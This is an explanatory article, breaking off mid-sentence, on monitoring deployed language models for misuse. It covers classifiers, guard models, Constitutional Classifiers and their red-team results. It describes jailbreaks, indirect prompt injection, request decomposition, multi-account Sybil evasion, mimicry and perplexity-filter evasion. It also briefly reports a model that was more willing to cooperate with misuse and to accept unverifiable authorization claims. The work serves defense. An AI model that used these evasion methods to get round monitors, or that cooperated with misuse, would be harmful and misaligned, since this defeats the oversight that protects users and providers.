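# Published research on detecting misuse of large language models, and its use in securing deployed systems

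## What misuse detection is, and what intrusion detection had already taught

Misuse detection for a large language model means noticing when someone uses the model to cause or prepare harm that its provider's rules forbid. The provider is the company that runs the model and offers access to it, such as OpenAI for GPT or Anthropic for Claude. Nearly all users want something ordinary, such as working code or a tidier email, but a few want help with malware or fraud, and some want to attack the service or its other users. There is too much traffic for staff to read it all, so providers build monitors. A monitor is a system, separate from the model's training, that reads the model's traffic or internal state and flags suspected misuse or attacks.

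Security researchers met most of the difficulties of misuse detection long before language models existed. Since about 1980 they have worked on intrusion detection, which means spotting attackers in records of computer and network activity. Their results explain why a monitor can perform very well on a test set and still be nearly useless once deployed.

### Where a monitor can look

A request begins when a person types into a chat window or a customer's program calls the provider's API, its interface for software. Each request is tied to an account. The provider's servers add the earlier turns of the conversation and any standing instructions from the business whose product the person is using. The model splits all this text into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each one. It uses the activations to produce its response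 one token at a time. If the model works as an agent, some of its output will be tool calls, which are commands to run code, open a web page or send a message. The result of each call comes back as more text for the model to read, and this loop can run for hours.

A monitor that checks prompts can stop a request before the model writes anything, but a prompt shows only what the user asked for. Checking the response shows whether the model helped, but by the time a harmful answer is complete, the user may have read most of it. Providers therefore check responses while the model is still writing them. For example, when OpenAI's system detects potentially unsafe content in its voice product GPT-Live, it can steer or interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message, or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation.

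A model's activations are available before the words they lead to, and a small classifier called an activation probe can read them with little compute. Only a party that runs the model can access its activations. Tool calls matter most for agents, since they record what the model did as well as what it wrote. Account data (payment details, network addresses, sign-up dates, past requests) can reveal patterns too weak to detect in any single conversation.

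Providers can't always determine basic facts about a user, such as nationality, from account data. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using two of its models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Whether a monitor checks the prompt or the outcome also determines which alerts count as correct. If a user asks for something forbidden and the model declines, a monitor on the prompt will flag the exchange, but a monitor on the outcome should not. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested this with pairs of cases and found that monitors flagged a large share of users whose harmful request the model was about to decline. An investigator looking for people with bad intentions may want those alerts,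 but an automatic system that interrupts conversations gains little from them. An engineer therefore has to decide which system to build before measuring either.

### Four different targets

The most familiar target of misuse detection is harmful use by customers. Here the adversary is the account holder, who wants the model's help with something like an intrusion tool or a scam. If the model would ordinarily refuse, the customer may try a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to provide what its safeguards are meant to withhold.

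In an indirect prompt injection attack, the user is the victim. Someone else plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the model reads while working for the user, and those instructions redirect the model, perhaps to send private files to a stranger. Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, distinguish this from direct injection, in which a user puts malicious text straight into the prompt, and which overlaps with jailbreaking. The distinction matters for enforcement because suspending the account involved in an indirect injection would punish the victim.

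A third target is copying the model. *Securing Large Language Models* (Abdali, Anarfi and colleagues, 2024) defines model extraction as an attack that uses a large number of queries and responses to extract a model's knowledge or parameters, for instance to train a smaller model that approximates it. Training one model on another's outputs is known as distillation, and it is illicit when the provider forbids it. Any one query can be harmless, such as a maths problem, so detection depends on the volume and pattern of queries, which may still not reveal the copying.

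Finally, misuse can involve stolen access. Someone who steals a customer's password or API key may make only permitted requests and run up the customer's bill, or may use an account with a clean history to hide harmful work. A classifier that reads the text of requests is of little use in the first case, because the evidence is in how the account's behaviour has changed.

Published surveys divide the field differently. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Kleinberg, Mozes and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle in which threats arise from what models can generate, developers respond with prevention measures such as content filters, and vulnerabilities in those measures, including jailbreaks, re-enable the original threats. This is useful because it separates the jailbreak from the harm it enables, such as a phishing email or malware. Li and Fung use four categories: prompt injection and jailbreaking;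 adversarial attacks such as poisoned training data; misuse by malicious actors; and risks intrinsic to autonomous agents, including agents that pursue goals of their own. Abdali and colleagues sort attacks by whether they target the model itself, its training or its use.

These classifications are organized by mechanism, which helps researchers who want to fix a mechanism. Someone building detection needs to know who the adversary is, who gets hurt and which records would show the misuse. None of Li and Fung's four categories is for stolen accounts, although intrusion detection researchers listed them from early on.

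### Why providers do not rely on refusals

Providers train their models to decline harmful requests, and this training has improved quickly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden hacking help, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI still combines this training with classifiers that monitor traffic, classifiers that read activations, offline detection, and stricter limits for accounts it considers higher-risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its jailbreak tests, which run without the production classifiers, as measuring only one layer of these defenses.

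One reason for the other layers is that an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a skilled attacker learns from each refusal, so the figure only illustrates how repeated attempts weaken the protection a high refusal rate gives. OpenAI's own multi-turn test likewise counts a success for the model only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all *n* attempts allowed.

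Training can also be less effective at preventing misuse in one model than in the model before it. In an automated audit, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to cooperate with human misuse and to accept claims of authorization it could not verify. Anthropic also found improvements in other areas, and changes to a model usually bring both improvements and regressions.

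A refusal by itself triggers no further action. Without a monitor, someone who was refused forty times today looks the same tomorrow as a new customer.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Three quantities describe how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. A fourth quantity, the base rate, is the share of all traffic that is harmful, and it does not depend on the monitor. Some papers use other terms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors built from language models, reports a miss rate, which is one minus recall, and a false alarm rate, which is the false-positive rate.

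Recall and the false-positive rate come from tests on labelled examples. Precision is what a reviewer lives with, and it depends on the base rate as well. Write $r$ for recall, $f$ for the false-positive rate and $\pi$ for the base rate. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability, gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

A service might have 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful conversations and 9,999,900 harmless ones. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 90 of the harmful conversations and 99,999 of the harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the flagged conversations would be harmful.

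| False-positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.05% still leaves more than fifty false alerts for each true one. Reviewing those 5,000 false alerts at five minutes each would take about 52 people a full working day. Raising recall hardly helps, because even a monitor that caught all 100 harmful conversations would have a precision of only 0.1% at a 1% false-positive rate. For half its alerts to be correct, the monitor in this example needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 111,000. Such a low rate is also hard to verify, since a test on 10,000 harmless conversations would most likely produce no false alerts.

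Precision depends on the base rate, so the base rate behind any published figure is worth checking. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors designed to predict a model's misconduct, reports precision at a base rate of 8%, a proxy drawn from the share of user queries that are malicious. Adjusting for the base rate is good practice, but the monitor in the example above, with its 1% false-positive rate, would have a precision of 89% at a base rate of 8% and only 0.09% at 1 in 100,000.

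The formula also shows how combining independent alerts can help. An alert from a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate multiplies the odds that a case is harmful by 90. One alert moves them from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,100. A second alert from an independent source would bring the probability to roughly 7%, and a third to 88%. Alerts are often not independent, though, because a toxicology lecturer who sets off one classifier will probably set off the next one too, and will do so again in later conversations. Extra evidence therefore helps to the extent that it differs from the evidence already collected. It could come from another kind of detector, a longer stretch of the account's history, or a human reading the whole exchange.

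### What intrusion detection found first

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates what share of alarms would be real at a small computer installation. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 belonged to an attack. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of alarms would be real. With a more believable detection rate of 70%, the share fell only to 58%. Raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduced the share to around 2%, at which point, he wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He concluded that such systems are limited more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to recognise attacks.

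Because nobody had run experiments on security staff, he turned to research on operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, and concluded that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He also observed that thieves had long known to test ordinary alarms during working hours, when guards are used to false ones. An attacker can likewise escape notice when a monitor sends its reviewers too many false alarms.

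Axelsson also compared his requirement with published results and found that several systems had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual for a given user or machine, did worst. Some signature detectors, which look for patterns of known attacks, came close to meeting the requirement, but in the largest test available their detection rates fell sharply on previously unseen attacks.

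He left open what he called the unit of analysis, meaning how much data a detector should examine before its result counts as a hit or a miss. Language models have made this question harder. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested a probe on 3,217 benign sessions, the longest of which ran to 1.02 million tokens. A probe that checks continuously has many chances to raise a false alert in a session that long. If each check had an independent false-positive rate of 0.01%, a session with a thousand checks would raise a false alert nearly 10% of the time. False-positive rates per token, per message, per session and per account are therefore different measures, and a paper that reports only one does not establish the others.

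Later work treated the base rate as a problem of policy as much as of detection. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is too costly, while ignoring signals makes the detector pointless, and proposes waiting-time policies in place of an immediate response to each alarm. A provider can also make the response mild. Interconnects' newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that flagged requests to Claude Fable 5 fall back to a somewhat weaker model, Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. More than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. The share that did could still be several percent, which would be intolerable if each flag led to a suspended account or a human review. Being switched to a weaker model is an annoyance, and a real one for a biologist whose requests are repeatedly flagged.

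In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why hardly anyone ran machine-learning anomaly detectors on real networks, even though many papers had reported success with them. They gave several reasons. Machine learning is good at recognising things similar to its training examples, but anomaly detection is meant to find attacks unlike any seen before. False alarms and missed attacks can both do serious harm, whereas a poor product recommendation does almost none. Ordinary network traffic varies so much that unusual traffic is not reliably hostile. Good test data was scarce. Operators who are told only that a connection is statistically odd don't know what to do next, a problem they called the semantic gap. Sommer and Paxson advised a narrow scope and a clear account of the threat, which is still sound advice for anyone considering a single detector for "misuse".

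### Attackers who adapt, and attackers who multiply

All these rates assume that harmful traffic stays as it was when measured. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, showed that this assumption is unreliable. They studied pH, a detector that monitors a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file or write to it. In the scheme behind pH, the detector records every run of six consecutive calls during normal operation and later counts the runs that are not in its record, which an attack usually produces in large numbers.

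In a mimicry attack, the attacker works out which sequences of system calls the detector accepts as normal and fits the harmful actions inside one of them. Wagner and Soto found that almost any system call could serve as padding, because an attacker can make it in a form that has no effect. They also found that most detectors ignored the arguments of a call, so opening the password file looked the same as opening a harmless library. Using such methods, they modified an off-the-shelf attack script so that the detector pH missed it. They argued that success makes a detector more likely to face such attacks, because attackers have reason to study whatever is widely deployed.

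The same lesson applies to language models, where an attacker can freely vary whatever a detector ignores. A person can phrase a request for an intrusion tool as part of an authorised security audit, or hide it among a day's ordinary programming requests. A decomposition attack splits the harmful task into requests that each look harmless, so a monitor that checks each request separately has nothing to detect.

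A monitor can respond by keeping evidence from earlier requests and judging the account as a whole, but an attacker can evade it by using many accounts. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) studied networks of computers that trust one another because they appear to be many separate parties. It showed that one party can pose as many unless a central authority vouches for identities or some quite unrealistic conditions hold. If a monitor raises an alert at the tenth suspicious request from an account, somebody with 200 accounts can send 1,800 such requests without triggering it.

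A provider issues its own accounts, which makes it a central authority of sorts and puts it in a better position than Douceur's networks. But it usually verifies only a phone number or a payment card, and must guess who is behind them. One of Douceur's proofs applies almost unchanged. If a check ties up a resource only while the check lasts, an attacker can reuse that resource to pass the check repeatedly and present as many identities as he likes. Phone verification has this weakness if the same number can verify one account after another. Douceur also warned that systems relying on identifiers issued by someone else, such as network addresses, should keep that dependence in mind, because an unrelated change elsewhere can remove the protection.

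### How language-model traffic differs

Some of the differences favour the defender. The traffic is mostly text that people can read, and a language model used as a monitor can explain in plain language why it flagged something, which narrows Sommer and Paxson's semantic gap (though the reasons may be wrong). The provider also runs the model that the attacker is trying to use, so it can read the model's activations, stop an answer partway through, or quietly restrict what the model will do for one account. Someone watching packets on a network could do none of these things. A provider can also keep its monitors on its own servers, whereas Wagner and Soto assumed that attackers would obtain a copy of any popular detector. Attackers therefore have to learn about the monitors from the outside, mostly by observing what gets blocked.

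Misuse is also harder to detect than intrusion. An intrusion detector looks for someone getting in without permission, which either happened or did not. A language model can receive the same words from a criminal and from the engineer whose job is to stop him, and both may want a working exploit for the same flaw. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. Better analysis of the text cannot fully separate two people who write the same text, so providers have started programmes that give vetted defenders wider access.

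Harm can also build up across a conversation. In OpenAI's tests on self-harm and violence, the user's intent typically becomes clear only from the whole exchange. Labelling such cases takes judgement, and two careful reviewers may disagree about when, or whether, the conversation turned harmful, which makes the base rate uncertain too. Axelsson also had to guess a base rate, the number of intrusions a small office would suffer in a day, but everyone agreed on what an intrusion was.

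## Classifiers that read prompts and responses

The most direct way to monitor a language model is to read its prompts and responses. A text classifier automates this by scoring how likely a prompt, a response or both together are to break a rule. If the score passes a threshold, the provider can block the text, cut off the response or send the case to a reviewer. The hard part is specifying the rule for the classifier. Early classifiers learned it from thousands of labelled examples, while many later ones take it as written text.

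### Learning a rule from examples

OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier is the best-documented early case. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) began with a taxonomy of sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and divided most of these categories by severity. Some subcategories specified allowed content, such as sex education or a hateful remark quoted in order to comment on it. The classifier was a small GPT model with its output layer replaced by eight small networks, one for each category it scored.

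Because harmful prompts are rare, training examples are hard to collect and alerts are hard to trust. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so someone labelling 10,000 random prompts would expect to find about four cases of self-harm. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. In each round, the classifier scored a large random sample of traffic, and annotators labelled a batch drawn from three streams: random texts, which kept the data tied to real traffic; texts with high scores, which were likely to be violations; and texts scoring near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. They then retrained the classifier on the new labels and repeated the process.

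To measure the benefit of active learning, they ran three rounds with it and three with random sampling, each time scoring 500,000 production samples and labelling about 2,000. About 40% of the samples chosen by active learning broke some rule, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the active learning samples and 0.03% of the random ones, a 22-fold difference. However, if the current classifier scores a kind of harm near zero, examples of it can enter the training data only through the random stream, where they are still rare.

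Public datasets were a poor substitute for real traffic as training data. Markov and colleagues evaluated their classifiers with AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall across thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of harmful cases in the test. Their self-harm classifier scored 0.063 on production traffic when trained on about 90,000 public examples. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled production samples raised it to 0.621.

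### Perplexity filters

A moderation classifier looks for harmful subject matter. In 2023 a different kind of signal became useful, because researchers had built an optimiser that searched automatically for a string of tokens which, added to a forbidden request, stopped a model from refusing it. The strings were mostly gibberish, and gibberish is easy to measure. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and perplexity is high when those probabilities are low. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that lets a prompt of $n$ tokens through only if

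$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) < T$$

The left side is the logarithm of the perplexity. The threshold $T$ was the highest value among a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so those requests passed by design. A second version applied the test to windows of ten tokens, which stops a long stretch of normal text from diluting a short stretch of gibberish.

Both versions caught almost every optimised string, but averaged over five models, the plain filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter 9%. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million conversations a day, 9% would be about 900,000 false alerts a day. Jain and colleagues concluded that dropping so many requests would be untenable, but that the score could still help alongside other signals, for example to find malicious users.

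Attackers who knew about the filter could partly evade it. When the optimiser also aimed for low perplexity, its strings nearly always passed the plain filter and passed the windowed one 20% of the time, but at that setting the attack worked about as well as no attack. Shortening the string from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attacker, with 52% of attempts succeeding as jailbreaks and 32% passing the windowed filter. Attackers can also write readable text. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that perplexity thresholds, tested on emails carrying planted instructions, worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens and poorly against one that produced fluent sentences. Keeping the filter still takes little extra computation, since the model computes these probabilities anyway.

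### Llama Guard and the policy in the prompt

Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, was an early guard model, meaning a language model trained or prompted to label text as allowed or forbidden under a written policy. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The model's input contains a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories. Because the first token gives the verdict, engineers can use that token's probability as a score and set a threshold on it.

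Meta's red team labelled 13,997 prompts and the responses to them. Inan and colleagues altered the training examples so that the guard would use the list of categories it was given, rather than one it had memorised. In some examples, they removed categories that the text did not violate. In others, they removed every category it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers.

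Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service each outscored the other on data labelled under its own rules. On prompts from Llama Guard's test set, Llama Guard scored an AUPRC of 0.945 and OpenAI's service scored 0.764. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's service led narrowly, 0.856 to 0.847. Llama Guard scored 0.837 on that set with its own categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's category names and descriptions. Adding two to four examples per category to the prompt helped more, raising the score to 0.872.

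About 48% of the prompts in Meta's dataset were unsafe, so even a random classifier would have scored nearly 0.5 on its test set. The score of 0.945 therefore does not show how precise the guard would be on traffic where harm is rare. Inan and colleagues list other limits: nearly all the training text was in English, and because the guard is itself a language model, the text it classifies may contain instructions that change its output.

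### Guards that read any policy

A classifier of the 2022 kind learns a policy only through labels that people produced by applying it, so changing a rule means relabelling and retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, take the policy and the content together and write out their reasoning before classifying the content. A developer can therefore revise the policy text and test the change the same day. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which the models are based, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements on policy-labelling tasks. OpenAI recommends this kind of classifier when a harm is new or changing, when examples are scarce, and when a good explanation matters more than speed.

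Many guard models judge text against built-in categories rather than a policy written by the user. *OwlSight* (2026), which compares monitors on its own rules, could pass each rule to gpt-oss-safeguard, Google's ShieldGemma and Llama Guard, but ran Alibaba's Qwen3Guard with its built-in categories. *RePolicy* (2026) also groups Qwen3Guard with the guards that use predefined categories, and lists DynaGuard as one that enforces a user's policy. Llama Guard has become less flexible in normal use. According to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Llama Guard 4 judges every input under Meta's taxonomy unless the developer overrides the standard call. The same paper tested Shieldstral, a small guard that accepts any policy, on the rules of the social network Bluesky. Accepting any policy can multiply the number of calls needed, since Shieldstral took ten per post, one for each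 type of harm.

Qwen3Guard deals with disagreement over policy by adding a third label, "controversial", to "safe" and "unsafe". According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team split its training data in half and trained a strict and a lenient classifier on each half by varying the mix of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked text as controversial where the two disagreed. An operator can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

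The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number out of 100, for prompts in three public test sets. The Qwen team ran the tests in the first five rows, and the last two rows come from OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025). The two groups gave their models different policy texts, so gaps of a few points between their results mean little.

| Model | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat | Aegis |
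|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 73.5 | 51.3 | 67.8 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 72.1 | 70.8 | 89.4 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen, 7B | 74.1 | 71.5 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, strict | 68.8 | 68.9 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, loose | 81.3 | 82.8 | 76.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 82.9 | 79.3 | – |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 79.8 | 81.0 | – |

Switching Qwen3Guard between modes changes its score by 12 to 15 points, more than most of the gaps between rival models. The test sets use different definitions of harmful content. The Qwen team found more inconsistency over prompts than over responses, and suggests that some dataset builders allow a borderline prompt because they assume the model will answer it safely, while others want to block it.

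The Qwen3Guard report gives its 8B model an average of 90.0 across seven English prompt benchmarks, ahead of PolyGuard at 87.0, but that average uses the better of the model's two modes on each benchmark. With one mode fixed throughout, the average is 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below PolyGuard. An operator can choose the better mode only by knowing which policy applies, so someone comparing guards should label a few hundred cases under their own policy and test the candidates on those.

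On its internal test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label matched. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6%, GPT-5 (thinking) 43.2% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. This measure is strict, since a guard that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, independently, would score 48%. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard was built from a model that scored only 32.5%, so the training in reading policies helped. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform these guards, and that they are slow and costly to run on everything. In some launches, the company had devoted as much as 16% of total compute to safety reasoning.

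### Does reasoning help?

Writing out reasoning before the verdict may not improve a classifier when the policy is fixed. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same 1-billion-parameter model on the same 127,465 examples, once to write its reasoning before the verdict and once to give only the verdict. Average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Generating the reasoning again changed the verdict on only about 5% of inputs, which suggests that the verdict was mostly determined before the reasoning was written. A 395-million-parameter classifier that cannot generate text scored 82.90 with about a hundredth of the compute.

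Another result in the same paper may matter more for monitoring rare misuse. At a strict false-positive rate, the small classifier kept much more of its recall than the reasoning guard did. The reasoning guard's scores bunched near 0 and 1, which left little room to set a precise threshold. Limiting false alerts to one in 100,000 requires scores that still separate cases at the top of the range.

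Na tested fixed labels that every model had seen in training, so these results don't show whether reasoning helps with unfamiliar policies. Handling such policies is the main reason to use a guard like gpt-oss-safeguard. Na also suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. *AdaGuard* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter guard to decide when to reason and when to answer directly, and tests it on policies held out from training. For now, a sensible approach is to use a reasoning guard for new rules and difficult cases, and to train a small classifier once a rule is stable and enough labels exist.

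### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, use a written policy to generate training data for a classifier, which doesn't read the policy when it runs. A small, fast classifier can therefore learn a detailed rule before developers have real examples of a rare harm. They built the system to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

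The developers start with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. Harmless entries include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines, and harmful entries include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then writes prompts covering each entry, along with harmful and harmless responses. Another model removes accidental refusals. To get more examples, the developers translate and paraphrase the existing ones, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent further attacks. Finally, they add harmless text from contractors to reduce false positives.

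Two classifiers learn from this data. The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to judge the whole prompt. The output classifier reads the response as the model writes it, and after each token it estimates whether the complete response will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the response. Write $y$ for the correct label of the full response (1 if harmful) and $p_t$ for the estimate after token $t$. The training loss for a response of $T$ tokens is

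$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{BCE}(y, p_t)$$

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, preserves the classifier's ability to predict ordinary text. Early in training, $p_t$ is the score at token $t$. By three-quarters of the way through training, it has become the highest score up to that token. This matches deployment, where one score above the threshold ends the response and later low scores can't reverse that. Training on the highest score from the start could be unstable, because only one token would supply the learning signal.

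*SentGuard* (2026) notes that checking a response at every token allows the fastest reaction but needs a guard call for each token and often judges half-finished thoughts, while waiting for the full response gives the best context but comes too late to intervene. SentGuard checks each sentence and shows it to the user only after the guard has cleared it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to forecast harm from an unfinished response, using Qwen3Guard to score sampled continuations.

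#### What the attacks on it showed

Sharma and colleagues offered people up to $15,000 for a single strategy that would get a model guarded by prototype classifiers to answer all ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying. None succeeded, even though an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's to count. When answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, the most successful participant got answers to six of the ten questions across all of their reports. However, the prototype could not have been deployed, because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

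The figures people usually quote, a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals and 23.7% in the computation needed to run the model, come from a later system with smaller classifiers, a longer list of harmless topics and a constitution limited to chemical weapons. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. The rise in refusals was measured on 5,000 ordinary conversations and amounted to 19 of them, which Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes as not statistically significant. At 10 million conversations a day, the same rise would mean 38,000 extra refusals, and it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. With a constitution covering the wider set of weapons, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

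The practical system had therefore faced mainly automated attacks, not the thousands of hours of human effort that the impractical one resisted. Anthropic narrowed this gap in February 2025 with a week-long public demonstration covering chemical weapons, which drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. For five days no one got the model to answer all eight questions. Four participants then did, one of them with what Anthropic judged a universal jailbreak. Attacking was easier than it would be in practice, because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week and an automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to work out whether the chemistry was right.

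### Judging a response with its prompt

A classifier given only the response can miss harm that is clear only in the context of the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier, which evaluates the response in light of the prompt. It checks the prompt first, then checks the response in batches of tokens as the model generates it. The system stores its computation on the prompt so that it doesn't have to process the prompt again for each batch. They ran their input classifier on the whole exchange, which required no special training.

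They then paid red-teamers to attack both designs and counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |

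The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run, because a larger model read the responses. The rate of vulnerabilities fell by about half, which is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the two designs had been equally vulnerable and each discovery independent, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance of finding two or fewer of the fifteen vulnerabilities in the smaller set of queries. The designs also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the separate classifiers and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much, since earlier work had found that the classifiers mattered more than the model behind them. The case for the exchange classifier rests at least as much on its design as on these results, because it can connect a prompt with its response and the separate classifiers could not.

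Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Two of the attacks that worked on the older design reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 32% and 49%. That loss might ruin a complicated procedure, though the gap between the two figures suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2026 production system, which adds activation probes and a first stage that uses little compute, reduced the defender's overhead to roughly 1%.

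### What an engineer can reuse

The policy should be written before the model is trained, because every later step depends on it. Markov and colleagues found that vague instructions made annotators rely on their own judgement, which gave the classifier inconsistent labels to learn from. They held regular sessions on borderline cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. Simple agreement between annotators and auditors was a misleading measure of label quality, because nearly all text is harmless and harmless text is easy to agree on. So for each category they audited ten samples that annotators had marked as violations and ten that the classifier scored above 50%. They also split the training data in two, trained a model on each half to score the other, and audited some of the cases where score and label disagreed. If more than 30% of the audited cases were mislabelled, annotators relabelled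 all the disagreements.

Harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones deserve as much effort as the harmful ones. An early version of OpenAI's classifier could score the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. To correct this, OpenAI built sentences from templates that applied the same insult to a group of people and to a household object. The Qwen team similarly paired a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake so that the guard would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. For a misuse monitor, the useful pairs are more alike, such as a working exploit and a patch for the same flaw, or a phishing email and a training exercise about phishing. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that a constitution needs its list of permitted topics to keep needless refusals down.

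Prompts and responses are best logged together, as well as classified together. Qwen3Guard labels whether a response is a refusal, separately from whether it is harmful, and its 4-billion-parameter version detected refusals with an F1 of 90 to 95 on two test sets. With both labels, a provider can send refused requests to investigators without interrupting the conversation.

The code around a classifier needs testing too. In the bug bounty on Anthropic's prototype, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged harmful text. Because of this error, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

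## Detectors that read a model's internal state, and two-stage systems

A language model has to interpret a conversation in order to reply, and its activations contain the results of that work. An activation probe takes these activations as input, while a separate text classifier has to repeat much of the work. The probe is small enough to score every token as the model writes, but in several published tests it makes more mistakes than a good language-model classifier. Providers therefore tend to use probes to select conversations for closer examination.

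### What a probe computes

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of several thousand numbers for that token. The vector also reflects the earlier tokens, so the activations at the last word of a question carry information about the whole question. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in this space, which means that a weighted sum of the numbers can detect them. For the activations $\psi_t$ at token $t$, a linear probe computes

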